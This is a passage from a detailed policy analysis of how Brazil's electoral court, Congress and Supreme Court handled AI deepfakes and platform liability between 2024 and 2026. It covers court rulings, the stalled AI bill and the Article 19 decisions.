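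The clearest harm in these reports was to women. Data Privacy Brasil recorded fake nude images of female candidates, and IVADO's *Quando a IA Interfere nas Eleições* (2025), drawing on DFRLab's research, reports that five women candidates were targeted with deepfake pornography. Five is a minimum, since the images may circulate in closed groups and a candidate may not want to draw attention to them.

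The relative calm of 2024 is also a poor guide to later elections. Although 2025 had no regular elections, the fact-checking organisation Observatório Lupa found 308% more AI-made false content that year than in 2024, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026).

### Regional courts add their own conditions

Court records show more clearly how the rules worked once someone complained. Leite and Azeredo searched the regional courts' panel decisions from March to December 2024 for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found 310. This total does not measure violations, because some of the decisions did not discuss the resolution and the search left out rulings by single judges. In the selection of cases they then examined in detail, judges applied conditions that are not in the deepfake paragraph.

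One condition was that the fake be convincing or harmful. In Icatu, in the state of Maranhão, someone used a fake voice-over to make the television presenter William Bonner seem to announce that the town's councillors had been found after three years missing. The regional court treated this as protected humour. It was stricter about a video from Santa Luzia in which local politicians seemed to confess to belonging to a criminal gang. The court reasoned that lawyers might find the editing crude, but that some of the town's 45,166 voters, who had all levels of education, could believe it.

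Judges also considered how far a video had spread. In Sergipe, the regional court accepted that someone had faked a candidate's voice to make him praise an opponent, but found no violation because nothing showed that the video had gone beyond a few WhatsApp groups. In Maranhão, posting a fake in a single open group of more than 700 members was enough for a violation.

Courts also disagreed about whether proving a deepfake requires expert analysis. In Pernambuco, the court ruled without it because it considered the voice manipulation obvious. In Minas Gerais, a local judge had barred a council candidate from elections for eight years and fined her R$50,000, partly over a supposed deepfake. The regional court annulled the judgment because no expert had examined the audio. This difference may be partly justified, since a wrongful fine is easier to repair than a wrongful ban from office. But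 as generated voices improve, fewer cases will be obvious to the ear, and expert reports take longer than the fast complaint procedure allows.

### The Fortaleza video

The TSE addressed the first of these conditions in a case from Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará. During the 2024 campaign for mayor, Evandro Leitão posted a video on TikTok in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to support him. AI had altered their speech so that they said a slogan meaning roughly "I'm with Leitão". His opponent in the case was André Fernandes, a rival candidate. The complaint alleged that the video was a deepfake, that Leitão had not disclosed the use of AI, and that he had broken the rules on foreign languages and manipulating voters' emotions.

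The trial judge fined Leitão R$15,000, half the statutory maximum. The regional court of Ceará cancelled the fine, finding that it could not conclude that such a video could favour or harm a candidacy. Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the TSE, acting alone, restored the fine, and Leitão appealed to the full court. TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026) records that the seven members unanimously upheld the fine on 8 May 2026, after a week-long online session.

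Leitão's lawyers argued that the rule targets subtle manipulation that voters cannot detect, and that this video was an obvious joke with crude editing. They cited regional decisions that required a deepfake to look real, and a Supreme Court ruling that protects satire and exaggeration. They also argued that the paragraph on deepfakes in Article 9-C applies only to falsehoods that could damage the election, because the article's opening sentence sets that condition. They said that Villas Bôas Cueva had re-examined the facts, which the TSE may not do in this type of appeal.

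Villas Bôas Cueva replied that the ban has an "objective nature", so falsifying digital content for electoral purposes violates it even without proof that the content could mislead a voter. He wrote that he had only changed the legal classification of the facts in the regional court's decision, without reopening them. He cited two 2025 decisions by single TSE justices as precedents. In one, André Mendonça had upheld a fine over a video in which Donald Trump seemed to endorse a local candidate.

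The wording of the ban supports this reading. It prohibits using a deepfake "to harm or to favour" a candidacy, which describes the purpose of the person who posts it, whereas the regional court had asked about the effect. The rule also means that judges do not have to guess what voters in a particular town will believe, a question the Maranhão court had answered differently in Icatu and Santa Luzia.

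The reasoning is thin on other points. The vote does not discuss the precedent on satire. Leitão had a weaker claim to it than a comedian would, because the video was his own advertisement, but an objective ban applies to comedians too. The vote also does not answer the argument about the article's structure, which had some basis. As Coura and colleagues note, Brazilian drafting rules treat a numbered paragraph as either a complement or an exception to the opening sentence, and the court did not explain which the deepfake ban is.

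The fine comes from an article of the Elections Law on anonymous online campaigning, which the TSE has extended to other abuses of free expression. The precedent that Villas Bôas Cueva quoted describes those abuses as injurious, defamatory or knowingly false information. The court had decided that the ban does not require deception, but it did not say whether the fine can apply to a falsehood that nobody is expected to believe, such as a fake endorsement by Taylor Swift.

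The case also shows how slowly the electoral courts settle what a new rule means. The TSE confirmed the fine more than eighteen months after the election, which Leitão had won. Four months later, the court changed its definition of a deepfake to require realism, a condition close to the one his lawyers had proposed.

### Should Congress have written the rules?

The Brazilian Report argued that the TSE had bypassed the democratic process, since changing electoral law is up to Congress. It also reported that more than 50 civil society and academic organisations had objected that the new rules on online advertising ignored public feedback. It added that justices had described the resolutions in interviews as a kind of "test drive" that might later extend to the wider internet. That remark is hard to reconcile with the court's mandate, which covers only elections.

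Cármen Lúcia's report and vote, attached to the signed text of TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), give the court's account of its consultation. The court held a public hearing on the drafts on 25 January 2024. For this resolution, she adopted the ideas in 58 suggestions, partly accepted 96 and rejected 243. Her grounds for rejection included conflict with the Constitution, statutes or case law and lack of technical benefit. TSE's *Análise de Contribuições*, a public table, lists her response to each suggestion. IDP's *Construindo Consensos* (2024), a technical note from a law school in Brasília, says the 2024 resolutions built on rules from earlier elections and on the court's own precedents.

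The court consulted the public, and about 39% of the suggestions had some effect on the text. That figure somewhat overstates outside influence, because the partly accepted suggestions include some from the court's own justices. The hearing was also only about six weeks before the deadline, which left little time for a second round of consultation on the revised draft.

Her answer on legal authority is shorter. The resolution cites the statutes that let the TSE issue instructions and adapt internet rules to new technology. In her vote, she quotes the sentence forbidding the court to create new sanctions, but she does not explain how platform liability without a court order, or the automatic finding of abuse, complies with it. She cites the platforms' duty of care and their social function under the Constitution as support for their duties. None of the seven justices dissented on AI. The only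 partial dissent concerned paid search results that use a rival's name as a keyword.

The Supreme Court's 2023 judgment gave the TSE better legal support, but Fachin had defended the 2022 resolution as a measure against obvious and harmful falsehoods. After the Fortaleza case, the deepfake ban also applied to videos that could not mislead anyone, so his defence no longer justified the whole ban.

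Several specialists who approve of the court's intervention still want legislation. Santano recommends that Congress extend the right to know about AI-made content beyond elections. Coura and colleagues praise the court's work but call relying only on its rule-making power "a precarious solution to a permanent challenge".

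## The AI bill that stalled in the Chamber of Deputies

Congress began work on a general AI law four years before the TSE adopted its first detailed AI rules, and each house has since approved a different bill. In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies passed Bill 21/2020, a short text mostly of principles. The Senate preferred to start again. A commission of jurists worked on the subject for the Senate from March to December 2022, according to a timeline by the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br, 2024). Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed Bill 2338/2023 (the AI bill) in May 2023, and the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024.

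### What the bill would do

The AI bill would regulate systems according to the harm they could cause. Vilela, writing after the Senate vote, lists four levels of risk: excessive, high, medium and low. The strictest rules would apply to the top two.

The bill would ban systems of excessive risk. Vilela's examples are systems that predict crimes and weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The ban would also cover government scoring of citizens by their conduct and systems that manipulate people into harmful behaviour. Police could use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding missing people.

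High-risk systems are those that influence important decisions about people, such as those in hiring, school admissions, public benefits or medical diagnosis. Developers and the companies or agencies that use these systems would have to assess their effects on fundamental rights, keep records, test for discriminatory results and arrange human supervision. The draft did not classify credit scoring as high-risk, and in July 2024 CGI.br listed this omission among the draft's contested points.

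People would have the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. A person affected by a high-risk system, such as a rejected job applicant, could also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for a human to review it.

The copyright chapter would require developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used for training. Copyright holders could refuse to let developers use their works, and developers of commercial systems would have to pay for the works they used. Research institutions, libraries, museums and archives could analyse works for non-commercial purposes without paying.

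Under the bill, fines would reach R$50 million per violation or, for companies, 2% of revenue, and the authorities could also suspend an AI system. The TSE's ordinary fine for a deepfake is capped at R$30,000. The data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate a national oversight system. Existing regulators would apply the law in their own sectors, and the ANPD would cover activities that have no regulator.

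The bill would change little for election campaigns. It would require developers to attach an identifier to synthetic content so that others could check its origin, which might help electoral judges establish that a video was AI-generated. But before the Senate vote, the bill's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed social networks' recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list. The approved text also leaves rules on online content that could affect free expression to separate legislation. Candidates would therefore still have to consult the TSE's resolutions to learn how they may use a cloned voice.

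### Two years in the Chamber

The delays began in the Senate. On 9 July 2024 Carlos Viana, who chaired the Senate's temporary committee on AI, postponed the vote indefinitely. He wanted to wait until after the October municipal elections, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024). Businesses and large technology companies were also objecting to the draft because they feared excessive regulation, and Congresso em Foco reported resistance to making companies liable for content. Gomes responded by cutting provisions that raised companies' costs, adding a simplified regime to encourage innovation and focusing the governance duties on high-risk systems.

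Those concessions made a deal possible. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the committee, which had received almost 200 amendments, approved the text without a roll call after the parties reached an agreement. The full Senate then took it up under an urgency procedure. The committee's text was number 199, and the official record of the Senado Federal for 10 December includes an amendment numbered 244, so senators had filed at least 45 more amendments after the committee's text. The Liberal Party (PL), Bolsonaro's party, asked for a separate vote on one of them.

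Almost four months passed in the Chamber before its president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee for the bill by signing the *Ato da Presidência* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025). The committee began work on 20 May 2025 and had ten plenary sessions to deliver its opinion, according to the company Brownpipe. A week later, it adopted a timetable that ran well past this deadline, with hearings from June to September (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). The committee was still holding seminars on 24 November, when members met in Fortaleza, according to *Informação Técnica* by the Chamber's legislative advisers Carneiro and Fernandes.

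The executive sent its supplementary bill in December 2025 to repair a constitutional defect in the Senate's text. A vote planned for 27 May 2026 did not take place. On 7 June, *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI among the main items of Congress's week, but two days later Motta ruled out a vote. By mid-July the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections, the trade publication Startupi reported in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Meanwhile, companies had to adapt to the TSE's requirements immediately.

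On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that 37 other proposals had also been attached to the bill. The elections ended on 25 October, but on 23 November Leitão's column *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026) still described the bill as stalled. The Chamber had not voted by early December.

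A new legislature takes office in February 2027. The Chamber's rules shelve many unfinished bills at that point but exempt those that came from the Senate, so the AI bill will remain pending. The special committee will dissolve, because temporary committees end with the legislature that created them.

### Explanations for the delay

*Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports the reasons Motta gave on 9 June for postponing the vote. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, other business was blocking the floor agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Talking to the Senate made sense because any changes by the Chamber would send the bill back there for another vote. A speaker in a Senado Federal debate had predicted that a text this complex would certainly come back changed. Motta's reasons explain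 the delay that week, but not why Ribeiro still had no finished report more than a year after the committee started.

Under the Constitution, only the President may propose laws that create executive bodies or reorganise their functions, but a senator wrote the AI bill, which gives the ANPD new powers. The Supreme Court has held that the President's signature does not cure this kind of defect, so a company fined under the law could have challenged the whole oversight system in court. This was a sensible reason to wait in 2025. It became much weaker that December, when the executive sent Congress its own bill, although Congress still has to pass that bill too.

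Deputies spend the months before a general election campaigning, which probably explains why nothing happened between July and October 2026. It does not explain the delay in 2025, when there were no regular elections. The Senate passed the bill about six weeks after the 2024 municipal run-offs, but the Chamber spent a similar period after the 2026 campaign on other matters.

Artists' associations and news publishers want AI developers to pay for the works they train on, and technology companies resist the obligation. According to Leitão, the large platforms want to leave copyright and risk classification to later regulation if they cannot stop the vote. He cites no document for this strategy, so his account shows that copyright is in dispute but not how much of the delay it caused. Gomes could satisfy some critics by narrowing the high-risk class, but copyright is difficult to settle by compromise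 because a duty to pay either covers commercial training or does not.

**Lobbying and fear of losing investment.** The best evidence that companies held up this bill comes from the Senate. In December 2024 Brasil de Fato named the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta among those resisting it, and by then Gomes had rewritten parts of it to meet business objections. However, in an August 2025 study, FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, complained that the lack of a specific legal framework created uncertainty for companies using AI. A business may want clear rules and still prefer another year of delay to rules it considers too expensive.

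Leitão describes a "big tech caucus" in the Chamber, a group of deputies aligned with the platforms who aim to delay the AI bill and Bill 4675/2025. The second bill would let Cade, the competition authority, impose special obligations on digital companies with revenue above R$50 billion worldwide or R$5 billion in Brazil. The lobbying letters he mentions concern this competition bill, and Nikolas Ferreira, a PL deputy, celebrated when the Chamber took it off the agenda in mid-November. The caucus's name comes from the government, which has an interest in blaming lobbyists for its difficulties in Congress.

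The competition bill tested this explanation within days. *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais* (Altoé, 2026) reports that the Chamber postponed it again on 24 November. Twenty Republican members of the US Congress had asked the White House to make the bill a priority in trade talks with Brazil. *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* (Câmara dos Deputados) reports that the Chamber passed it anyway on 3 December. Deputies also rejected amendments that would have weakened it, including one to let Cade designate a company only after a final conviction and one to give Congress the final decision on designations.

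Lobbying can therefore delay a technology bill in the Chamber, but a determined majority can still pass one. The competition bill was easier to pass in some ways. The executive had proposed it, so it could not be challenged as having been introduced by the wrong branch of government. It gave one existing agency a new task and did not deal with copyright. Motta also stressed that it expressly forbids interference in content moderation or free expression, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*.

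AI does not split Congress neatly into left and right. Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso* (2026) found lawmakers from different ideological camps proposing AI bills, though they may still disagree about what the law should say. Brownpipe's list of the special committee's officers includes members of Lula's Workers' Party, the PL and the free-market party Novo. Gomes, who steered the bill through the Senate, also belongs to the PL. The sharper conflict is about speech. Ferreira attacked even the competition bill as a path to censorship, and the speaker in the Senate debate felt the need to say that the AI bill was not the "fake news" bill.

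### The fake news bill and the Electoral Code

The "fake news" bill, number 2630/2020, would have imposed transparency duties on large platforms and required them to act against certain illegal content. The Senate passed it in June 2020. The Chamber approved an urgency procedure in April 2023, but the rapporteur, Orlando Silva, asked to cancel the 2 May vote because he lacked enough support. Google had placed a message against the bill on its Brazilian home page, and conservative deputies, many of them evangelical, had denounced it as censorship. Leitão says the free-speech argument defeated it. In April 2024 Arthur Lira, then the Chamber's president, abandoned the text and announced a working group to start over.

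This bill was still pending when the Supreme Court upheld the TSE's disinformation order in December 2023. Fachin's opinion had seemed to assume that the electoral court's rules would be temporary, but because the bill failed, they were not. Congress had also been trying to rewrite electoral law. The proposed Electoral Code (PLP 112/2021), which the Chamber passed in September 2021, would merge the scattered election statutes into one law of almost 900 articles. The Chamber's version would let Congress suspend a TSE resolution that went beyond the court's powers, as the Constitution already lets it do with executive regulations. That power would have given deputies a direct way to challenge the 2022 order and the 2024 deepfake ban.

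The Senate's constitution committee approved an amended version in August 2025 that included rules on AI in campaigns, but the full Senate did not vote on it in time for the 2026 elections. Under Article 16 of the Constitution, a law that changes the electoral process cannot apply to an election held within a year of its taking effect, so Congress had to finish by early October 2025. The TSE had until 5 March 2026 because its resolutions are exempt from the one-year rule, on the grounds that, formally, they only carry out existing law. This justification for the extra five months weakens as a resolution creates more duties of its own.

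After the 2026 elections, Motta tried again with a much smaller project. On 28 October he announced a working group to add rules for digital platforms to the Electoral Code, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta quer votar sistema distrital misto e regras para redes sociais*. He argued that campaigns already had clear criteria for print, radio and television and needed them online too, and he denied that he wanted censorship. Jornal de Uberaba's *Motta anuncia grupo de trabalho para discutir propaganda eleitoral nas redes sociais* (2026) reported on 11 November that the group would have 19 deputies from 19 parties and 15 days to make a proposal.

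The group, which was given 15 days on 11 November, never met. Motta had promised a vote by mid-November, but that schedule already made one unlikely. Jornal de Brasília's *Projeto para estabelecer regras para redes sociais nas eleições trava na Câmara* (2026) reported on 2 December that the project would probably slip to 2027.

### Seventy-seven days

The TSE opened the revision of its rules with an ordinance on 15 December 2025 and adopted the new text, which included limits on chatbots, 77 days later, on 2 March 2026. By then, the AI bill had been in Congress for more than two and a half years.

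| | TSE's 2026 AI rules | AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | The court's own rules of 2019 and 2024 | A new draft based on the jurists' work |
| Who must agree | A majority of seven judges | Both houses and the President of the Republic |
| Deadline | 5 March of the election year | Ten sessions for the Chamber's committee, with no penalty for missing them |
| Subject | Election campaigns | Hiring, health, policing, copyright and many other fields |
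| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Waiting for a vote in the Chamber |

The comparison makes the court look somewhat better than it should, because the court was revising rules it had already written and tested, while Congress was designing a new oversight system. A fairer comparison is how each body handles deadlines. If the TSE had missed its 5 March deadline, it would have had to use its old rules for the October vote. The Chamber's committee missed its ten-session limit and continued holding hearings.

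The number of people who can stop a text also matters. At the TSE, four of the seven judges are enough to approve one, and in March 2026 nobody dissented on AI. The AI bill had to pass a Senate committee and the Senate floor before it reached the Chamber. There it needs a rapporteur willing to finish a report, a president willing to schedule a vote and a majority on the floor. If deputies change anything, the Senate votes again. Anyone who wants to delay the bill needs to succeed at only one of these points, and the reason can differ each time. This is probably why no single explanation fits the whole two years. The constitutional defect was a good reason for delay in 2025, and by mid-2026 the election could also be used as one.

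The AI bill's breadth adds to the problem because each subject brings its own opponents. A dispute over musicians' royalties, for example, can hold up rules on police use of facial recognition. A narrower bill, on consumers' rights regarding AI, advanced while the larger one was stalled. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved it in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It provides for transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits against discrimination, all of which are close to parts of the larger bill. But committee approval is only an early step, and a narrow subject does not guarantee progress. Motta's working group, whose 19 members had only campaign advertising to discuss, never met.

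The working group also had no election approaching. The next regular vote, for mayors and councillors, is in October 2028, so a law on campaigning could take effect as late as October 2027 and still apply to it. The rules would also govern the deputies' own campaigns, which gave them another reason to hesitate, one that the TSE's judges do not share. Brazil's reformers gave a similar reason for taking control of elections away from legislators in 1932.

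The United States is a rough check on this account, because its Federal Election Commission (FEC) also considered an AI rule for a national election. In May 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to clarify that an existing ban on fraudulently speaking in another candidate's name covers deepfakes. The commissioners split three to three on whether to seek public comment. They sought comment after a second petition that summer, but in September 2024, less than two months before the presidential election, they declined to write a new rule.

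The FEC also had a specialised mandate, a narrow question and an election date, but it did not act as the TSE did, so those conditions are not enough to produce regulation. Unlike at the TSE, members of either party can block a rule at the FEC, because a rule needs four votes and no more than three of the six commissioners can belong to one party. The FEC also had no equivalent of the 5 March deadline or of the TSE's mandate to keep online campaign rules current, and its chairman, Sean Cooksey, argued that a new rule would exceed its authority.

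One American case is not enough to separate these causes, and strong US constitutional protection of political speech might have discouraged a deepfake ban under any voting rule. Still, the result fits an explanation based on veto points, deadlines and legal mandate better than one based on the narrowness of the subject. The FEC settled for an interpretive rule that applies the existing ban whatever technology a campaign uses. This rule is close to the limit Aras wanted to set for the TSE in 2022.

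## The Supreme Court cases on platform liability

While the fake news bill was failing in Congress, two old lawsuits pending before the Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, or STF) raised the same issue of when a platform has to pay for harm done by its users' posts. The court decided them in June 2025, rewriting the general rule on platform liability, and revised its own text a year later. It exempted elections from the new rule, so the TSE's stricter duties on AI content stayed in place, although the court did not rule on whether they were valid.

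### Article 19 and the two appeals

Under Article 19 of the Marco Civil, the internet law of 2014, a platform is liable for harm caused by a user's post only if it disobeys a specific court order to remove the post. The order must identify the post clearly, which in practice means giving its exact URL. The article's stated purpose, as quoted by Itabira Online, is to ensure freedom of expression and prevent censorship.

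*The Last Breaths of Brazil's Marco Civil?* (2025), a book chapter on the law's history, explains that reformers wanted to end earlier case law that encouraged platforms to delete whatever anyone complained about. The rule has two exceptions. Under Article 21, a platform must remove intimate images posted without consent once the victim notifies it. Copyright claims follow copyright law, a concession to rights holders whose lobbying was blocking the bill.

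Neither appeal concerned elections or AI. According to the STF's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, RE 1037396 began when someone created a fake Facebook profile in the name of a woman who had no account and used it to insult people. She reported the profile through Facebook's reporting tool, but Facebook left it up. A small-claims court ordered Facebook to delete the profile but refused her damages. On appeal, judges awarded damages, reasoning that the Marco Civil could not override consumers' constitutional guarantees, according to the STF's *RE 1037396 RG / SP* (2018). Facebook argued that it owed nothing because it had obeyed the order to delete the profile.

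RE 1057258 began with a group on Orkut, Google's former social network, that called a teacher "ugly" and "unbearable". Orkut reviewed her complaint and found no violation. The courts ordered it to delete the group and compensate her.

Both appeals reached the Supreme Court in 2017, according to *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in WILMap, a Stanford database on the liability of online services. After Bolsonaro's supporters attacked the seats of government on 8 January 2023, the court twice announced a date for judgment, but the cases were still pending that December.

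### Two conflicting rules in 2024

The TSE therefore introduced liability without a court order, in Article 9-E of its advertising resolution, while Article 19 was in force and under challenge. This was partly a return to earlier practice. Even after the Marco Civil took effect, electoral judges sometimes held platforms liable once a candidate or party had notified them. Electoral legislation and the TSE's rules later made liability depend on a court order. Article 57-B of the Elections Law still contains a version of Article 19 for paid posts.

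A platform that received a report of an unlabelled deepfake in October 2024 could not be sure which rule would prevail. The ranking of statutes above resolutions favoured the platforms, but the Supreme Court had recently upheld the TSE's 2022 order against disinformation and could strike down Article 19 at any time.

### The ruling of June 2025

On 26 June 2025 the court held, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 was partially unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Correio Braziliense's *Moraes* (2025) reported that Alexandre de Moraes, whose vote had brought the count to seven to one earlier that month, argued that platform self-regulation had failed. André Mendonça, Edson Fachin and Nunes Marques dissented. Fachin had written the opinion upholding the TSE's 2022 order, but his dissent is compatible with that opinion because the order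 fined platforms only for disobeying a court.

The justices then agreed on a thesis, a numbered text that all Brazilian courts must follow. It sets different conditions for different content:

- For most crimes and unlawful acts, and for accounts reported as fake, a platform becomes liable if it fails to act after a notice from outside the courts.
- For crimes against honour, such as defamation, it still becomes liable only if it disobeys a court order. But once a judge has found a post offensive, all social networks must remove identical copies after a notice.
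- For paid posts and content spread by networks of bots, the 2025 text presumed the platform liable even without a notice. The platform could escape by proving that it had acted diligently and within a reasonable time.
- For a closed list of serious crimes, it must remove content immediately, without waiting for a notice.

The last rule is the duty of care, which covers content involving crimes against democratic institutions, terrorism, encouraging suicide or self-harm, discrimination, crimes against women, sexual and other serious crimes against children and vulnerable people, and human trafficking. A platform breaches this duty only if it fails systemically, by not adopting adequate measures to prevent or remove such content. Under the thesis, adequate measures are those that give the highest level of safety current technology allows for that type of service. A single overlooked post does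 not breach the duty and comes under the notice rule instead.

Users whose posts a platform removes under the duty of care can sue to restore them, but even if they win, the platform owes them no compensation. A platform therefore risks more money by keeping an unlawful post than by wrongly removing a lawful one. This imbalance remains even though the court ruled out strict liability, which means a claimant must still show fault where the thesis does not presume it.

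The court also kept Article 19 for email, closed video meetings and private messages. It told platforms to publish moderation rules, open complaint channels, issue annual transparency reports and maintain a legal representative in Brazil.

The list of serious crimes does not include deepfakes or lies about candidates, so a forged video of a politician comes under the duty of care only if it amounts to one of the listed crimes.

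### The exception for elections

The most important sentence for the TSE, in item 2 of the thesis, makes platforms subject to civil liability until new legislation is enacted, except where "the specific provisions of electoral legislation and the normative acts issued by the TSE" apply. The Supreme Court kept this wording in 2026.

The exception prevents the general regime from displacing the TSE's rules. It does not establish that all of those rules are lawful, so a platform sued under Article 9-E could still argue that the TSE had no power to create that liability. The exception also preserves two conflicting sets of rules, because the Elections Law requires a court order for paid posts and Article 9-E does not mention one.

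In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, a note from three Brazilian research and advocacy groups, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) agree that the Supreme Court did not require election rules to follow its thesis, but argue that the Court's reasoning still applies to those rules. If Article 19's court-order requirement protects democracy too little, they reason, so does the same requirement in the Elections Law. This is a good argument for Congress or the Supreme Court to change the law, but a weaker one for the TSE to act on, because it cannot set aside a statute by resolution.

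The TSE revised its liability rules in March 2026, before the Supreme Court had finished revising its own. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* extends Article 9-E from unlabelled AI content to any content that breaks the TSE's AI bans, including a correctly labelled cloned voice, which the 2024 text did not cover. It also adds political violence against women and copies of content that an electoral court has already ordered removed. Nunes Marques drafted the resolution and Mendonça voted for it, although both had dissented in 2025 when the Supreme Court weakened the court-order rule for platforms in general.

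For paid posts, the TSE kept the court-order requirement but added four exceptions: false or technically unproven claims that discredit the voting system, incitement to crimes against the democratic state, posts promoting a break with the constitutional order, and political violence against women. The exceptions do not include unlabelled AI content. When an exception applies, the platform must remove the post without a court order, tell the user why and allow an appeal.

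### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

The new regime applies from 5 August 2025, when the court published the minutes of its judgment, and also covers older posts that remained online after that date. The Trump administration cited the ruling among its reasons for a 40% tariff on Brazil that took effect on 6 August, according to a review of Brazilian digital policy by the law firm Covington (2025).

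Thirteen motions for clarification followed. These ask a court to explain or correct a ruling, and platforms used them to seek narrower duties. Brasil de Fato's *STF julga recursos contra responsabilização de big techs por conteúdos ilegais* (2026) reported that the justices took up the platforms' motions on 10 June 2026. They finished a week later. The final text, reproduced in *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026) from the federal appeals court for Minas Gerais (TRF6), keeps the 2025 structure but changes several conditions.

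A platform that ignores a valid notice is now jointly liable with the author, so the victim can claim the full amount from either. In return, platforms gained a defence if they examined the complaint carefully and can show reasonable doubt about whether the content was unlawful. Mendonça and Nunes Marques opposed joint liability, and Flávio Dino opposed the defence. The court also extended the exception for crimes against honour to civil wrongs against honour.

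For paid posts and bots, the court replaced the "presumption of liability" with a presumption of fault that the platform can rebut. The free-expression group ARTIGO 19 (2025) had listed the original presumption among the ruling's problems. The court also replaced a reference to "chatbot or robots" with one to artificial mechanisms that spread unlawful content. The thesis covers content made by third parties, so neither version settles who is liable when a company's own chatbot produces unlawful text or images.

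Platforms had 60 days to implement the duty of care. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers* (2026) counts the period from 18 June, which puts the deadline at 17 August, just as official campaigning was beginning. According to the firm, the justices discussed but did not adopt detailed requirements for a valid notice, a rule limiting the duty of care to manifestly unlawful content, and time limits for removing posts or answering notices.

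### An unlabelled video and no court order

Suppose that in September 2026 a campaign posts a realistic, unlabeled AI video in which a rival candidate admits to taking a bribe. The rival reports it through the channel that the TSE requires the platform to provide for candidates, but does not go to court. The platform leaves the video up.

Under the old Article 19 it owes nothing, because no judge has ordered it to act.

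Without its exception for elections, the Supreme Court's general rule probably leads to the same result. A false confession to bribery damages the candidate's honour, and the court still requires a court order before a platform can be liable for wrongs against honour. The missing AI label does not help the candidate outside election law, because Brazil has no general law that makes a video unlawful merely for lacking one. If the video breached some other law, the platform would be liable after the notice unless it could show reasonable doubt.

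Under Article 9-E of the TSE's rules, however, the platform is jointly liable if it does not remove unlabelled AI content "immediately" during the election period, whether or not the video also defames anyone. The article does not offer a defence of reasonable doubt, so a platform that cannot tell whether the recording is genuine has less protection under the election rules than under the general rule.

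| Variation on the example | Old Article 19 | Supreme Court's general rule | TSE's 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public post | Order needed | Order needed, because the video harms the candidate's honour | No order mentioned; immediate removal |
| Paid post | Order needed | Fault presumed, even without a notice | Unclear: Article 9-E mentions no order, but the rule on paid posts requires one |
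| Copy of a video that a court has already ordered removed | New order needed | Identical copies must go after a notice | Identical or substantially equivalent copies must go once the platform knows of the decision |
| Private message between individuals | Order needed | Order needed | Rules on electoral advertising do not apply if the recipient consented to the message |

The Supreme Court imposes stricter liability on platforms for paid posts because they approve the advertisements. The TSE's election rules can be read the opposite way, as giving a platform more protection when it is paid to spread a video. Boselli and colleagues asked the TSE to state which of its articles prevails.

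The 2026 text still does not specify when "immediately" starts for ordinary posts. A new complication is that no further order is necessary under the item on copies, which might imply that the other items do need one. That reading is possible, but it would leave Article 9-E with little purpose, since platforms were already liable for disobeying orders. In the example, the candidate's report is the most sensible starting point, because from then on the platform cannot say it did not know about the video. A judge would still have to decide afterwards whether the platform should pay.

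### What remains unsettled

According to STF's *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, the justices unanimously declared the Supreme Court's judgment final without waiting for publication of the full decision. That settles both the partial unconstitutionality of Article 19 and the exception for elections. Courts still have to decide what makes a notice valid and how quickly a platform must respond.

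No challenge to the TSE's 2026 resolution appears to be pending in the Supreme Court. If someone brings one, the TSE can cite the 2023 judgment on its disinformation order, but whether Article 9-E can validly impose liability without an order would be a new question.

The main rulings on AI content in 2026 also left open whether a platform that ignores a user's report has to pay. In August the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral upheld the removal of an unlabelled AI video, saying that courts may intervene when there are signs that synthetic content could mislead voters. That decision dealt with removing the video, so it did not address the question of payment.

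The TSE's largest case against a platform that autumn also rested on a court order. Lula's coalition accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, of restricting the reach of its posts and neglecting its duties on synthetic content, among other things. Marco Aurélio Bellizze, an auxiliary judge at the TSE, issued an urgent order with a daily fine of R$500,000 for disobedience (Maia, 2026, *Bellizze, do TSE, proíbe Meta de restringir alcance de posts de candidatos*). The full court endorsed the order, which contained 17 instructions, including to check the labels on 1,204 posts and to repair the system for labelling synthetic content.

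On 10 November the TSE fined Meta R$7.5 million. The decision was unanimous, according to *TSE condena Meta a pagar R$ 7,5 milhões por falhas eleitorais* (Emerenciano, 2026). The fine covers three days at R$500,000 and six at R$1 million. Bellizze explains in *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (TSE, 2026) that Meta was fined because it complied late and only in part, and because it supplied information in a foreign language, in aggregated data or in general statements. Meta had checked the 1,204 posts but had not proved that it repaired the labelling system. He found no proof that Meta had meant to favour a candidate.

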